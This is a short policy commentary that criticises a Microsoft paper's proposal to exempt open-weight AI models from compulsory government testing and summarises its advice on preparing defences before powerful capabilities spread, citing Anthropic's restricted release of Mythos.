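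Microsoft wants to exempt all open-weight models from compulsory government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. An exemption based on the developer's size would serve that purpose better. Testing before release is also more useful for published weights than for a service, because nobody can recall the weights. Under Microsoft's exemption, a large American company could avoid the test by publishing its model's weights, even though that is the riskier form of release.

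For models from abroad, Microsoft's paper mostly recommends preparation. Powerful abilities usually appear first in a few leading models and spread later, and the paper proposes using the time in between to repair software, protect critical infrastructure and improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos gave software defenders about two months to prepare, and a government that could delay releases could give them longer.
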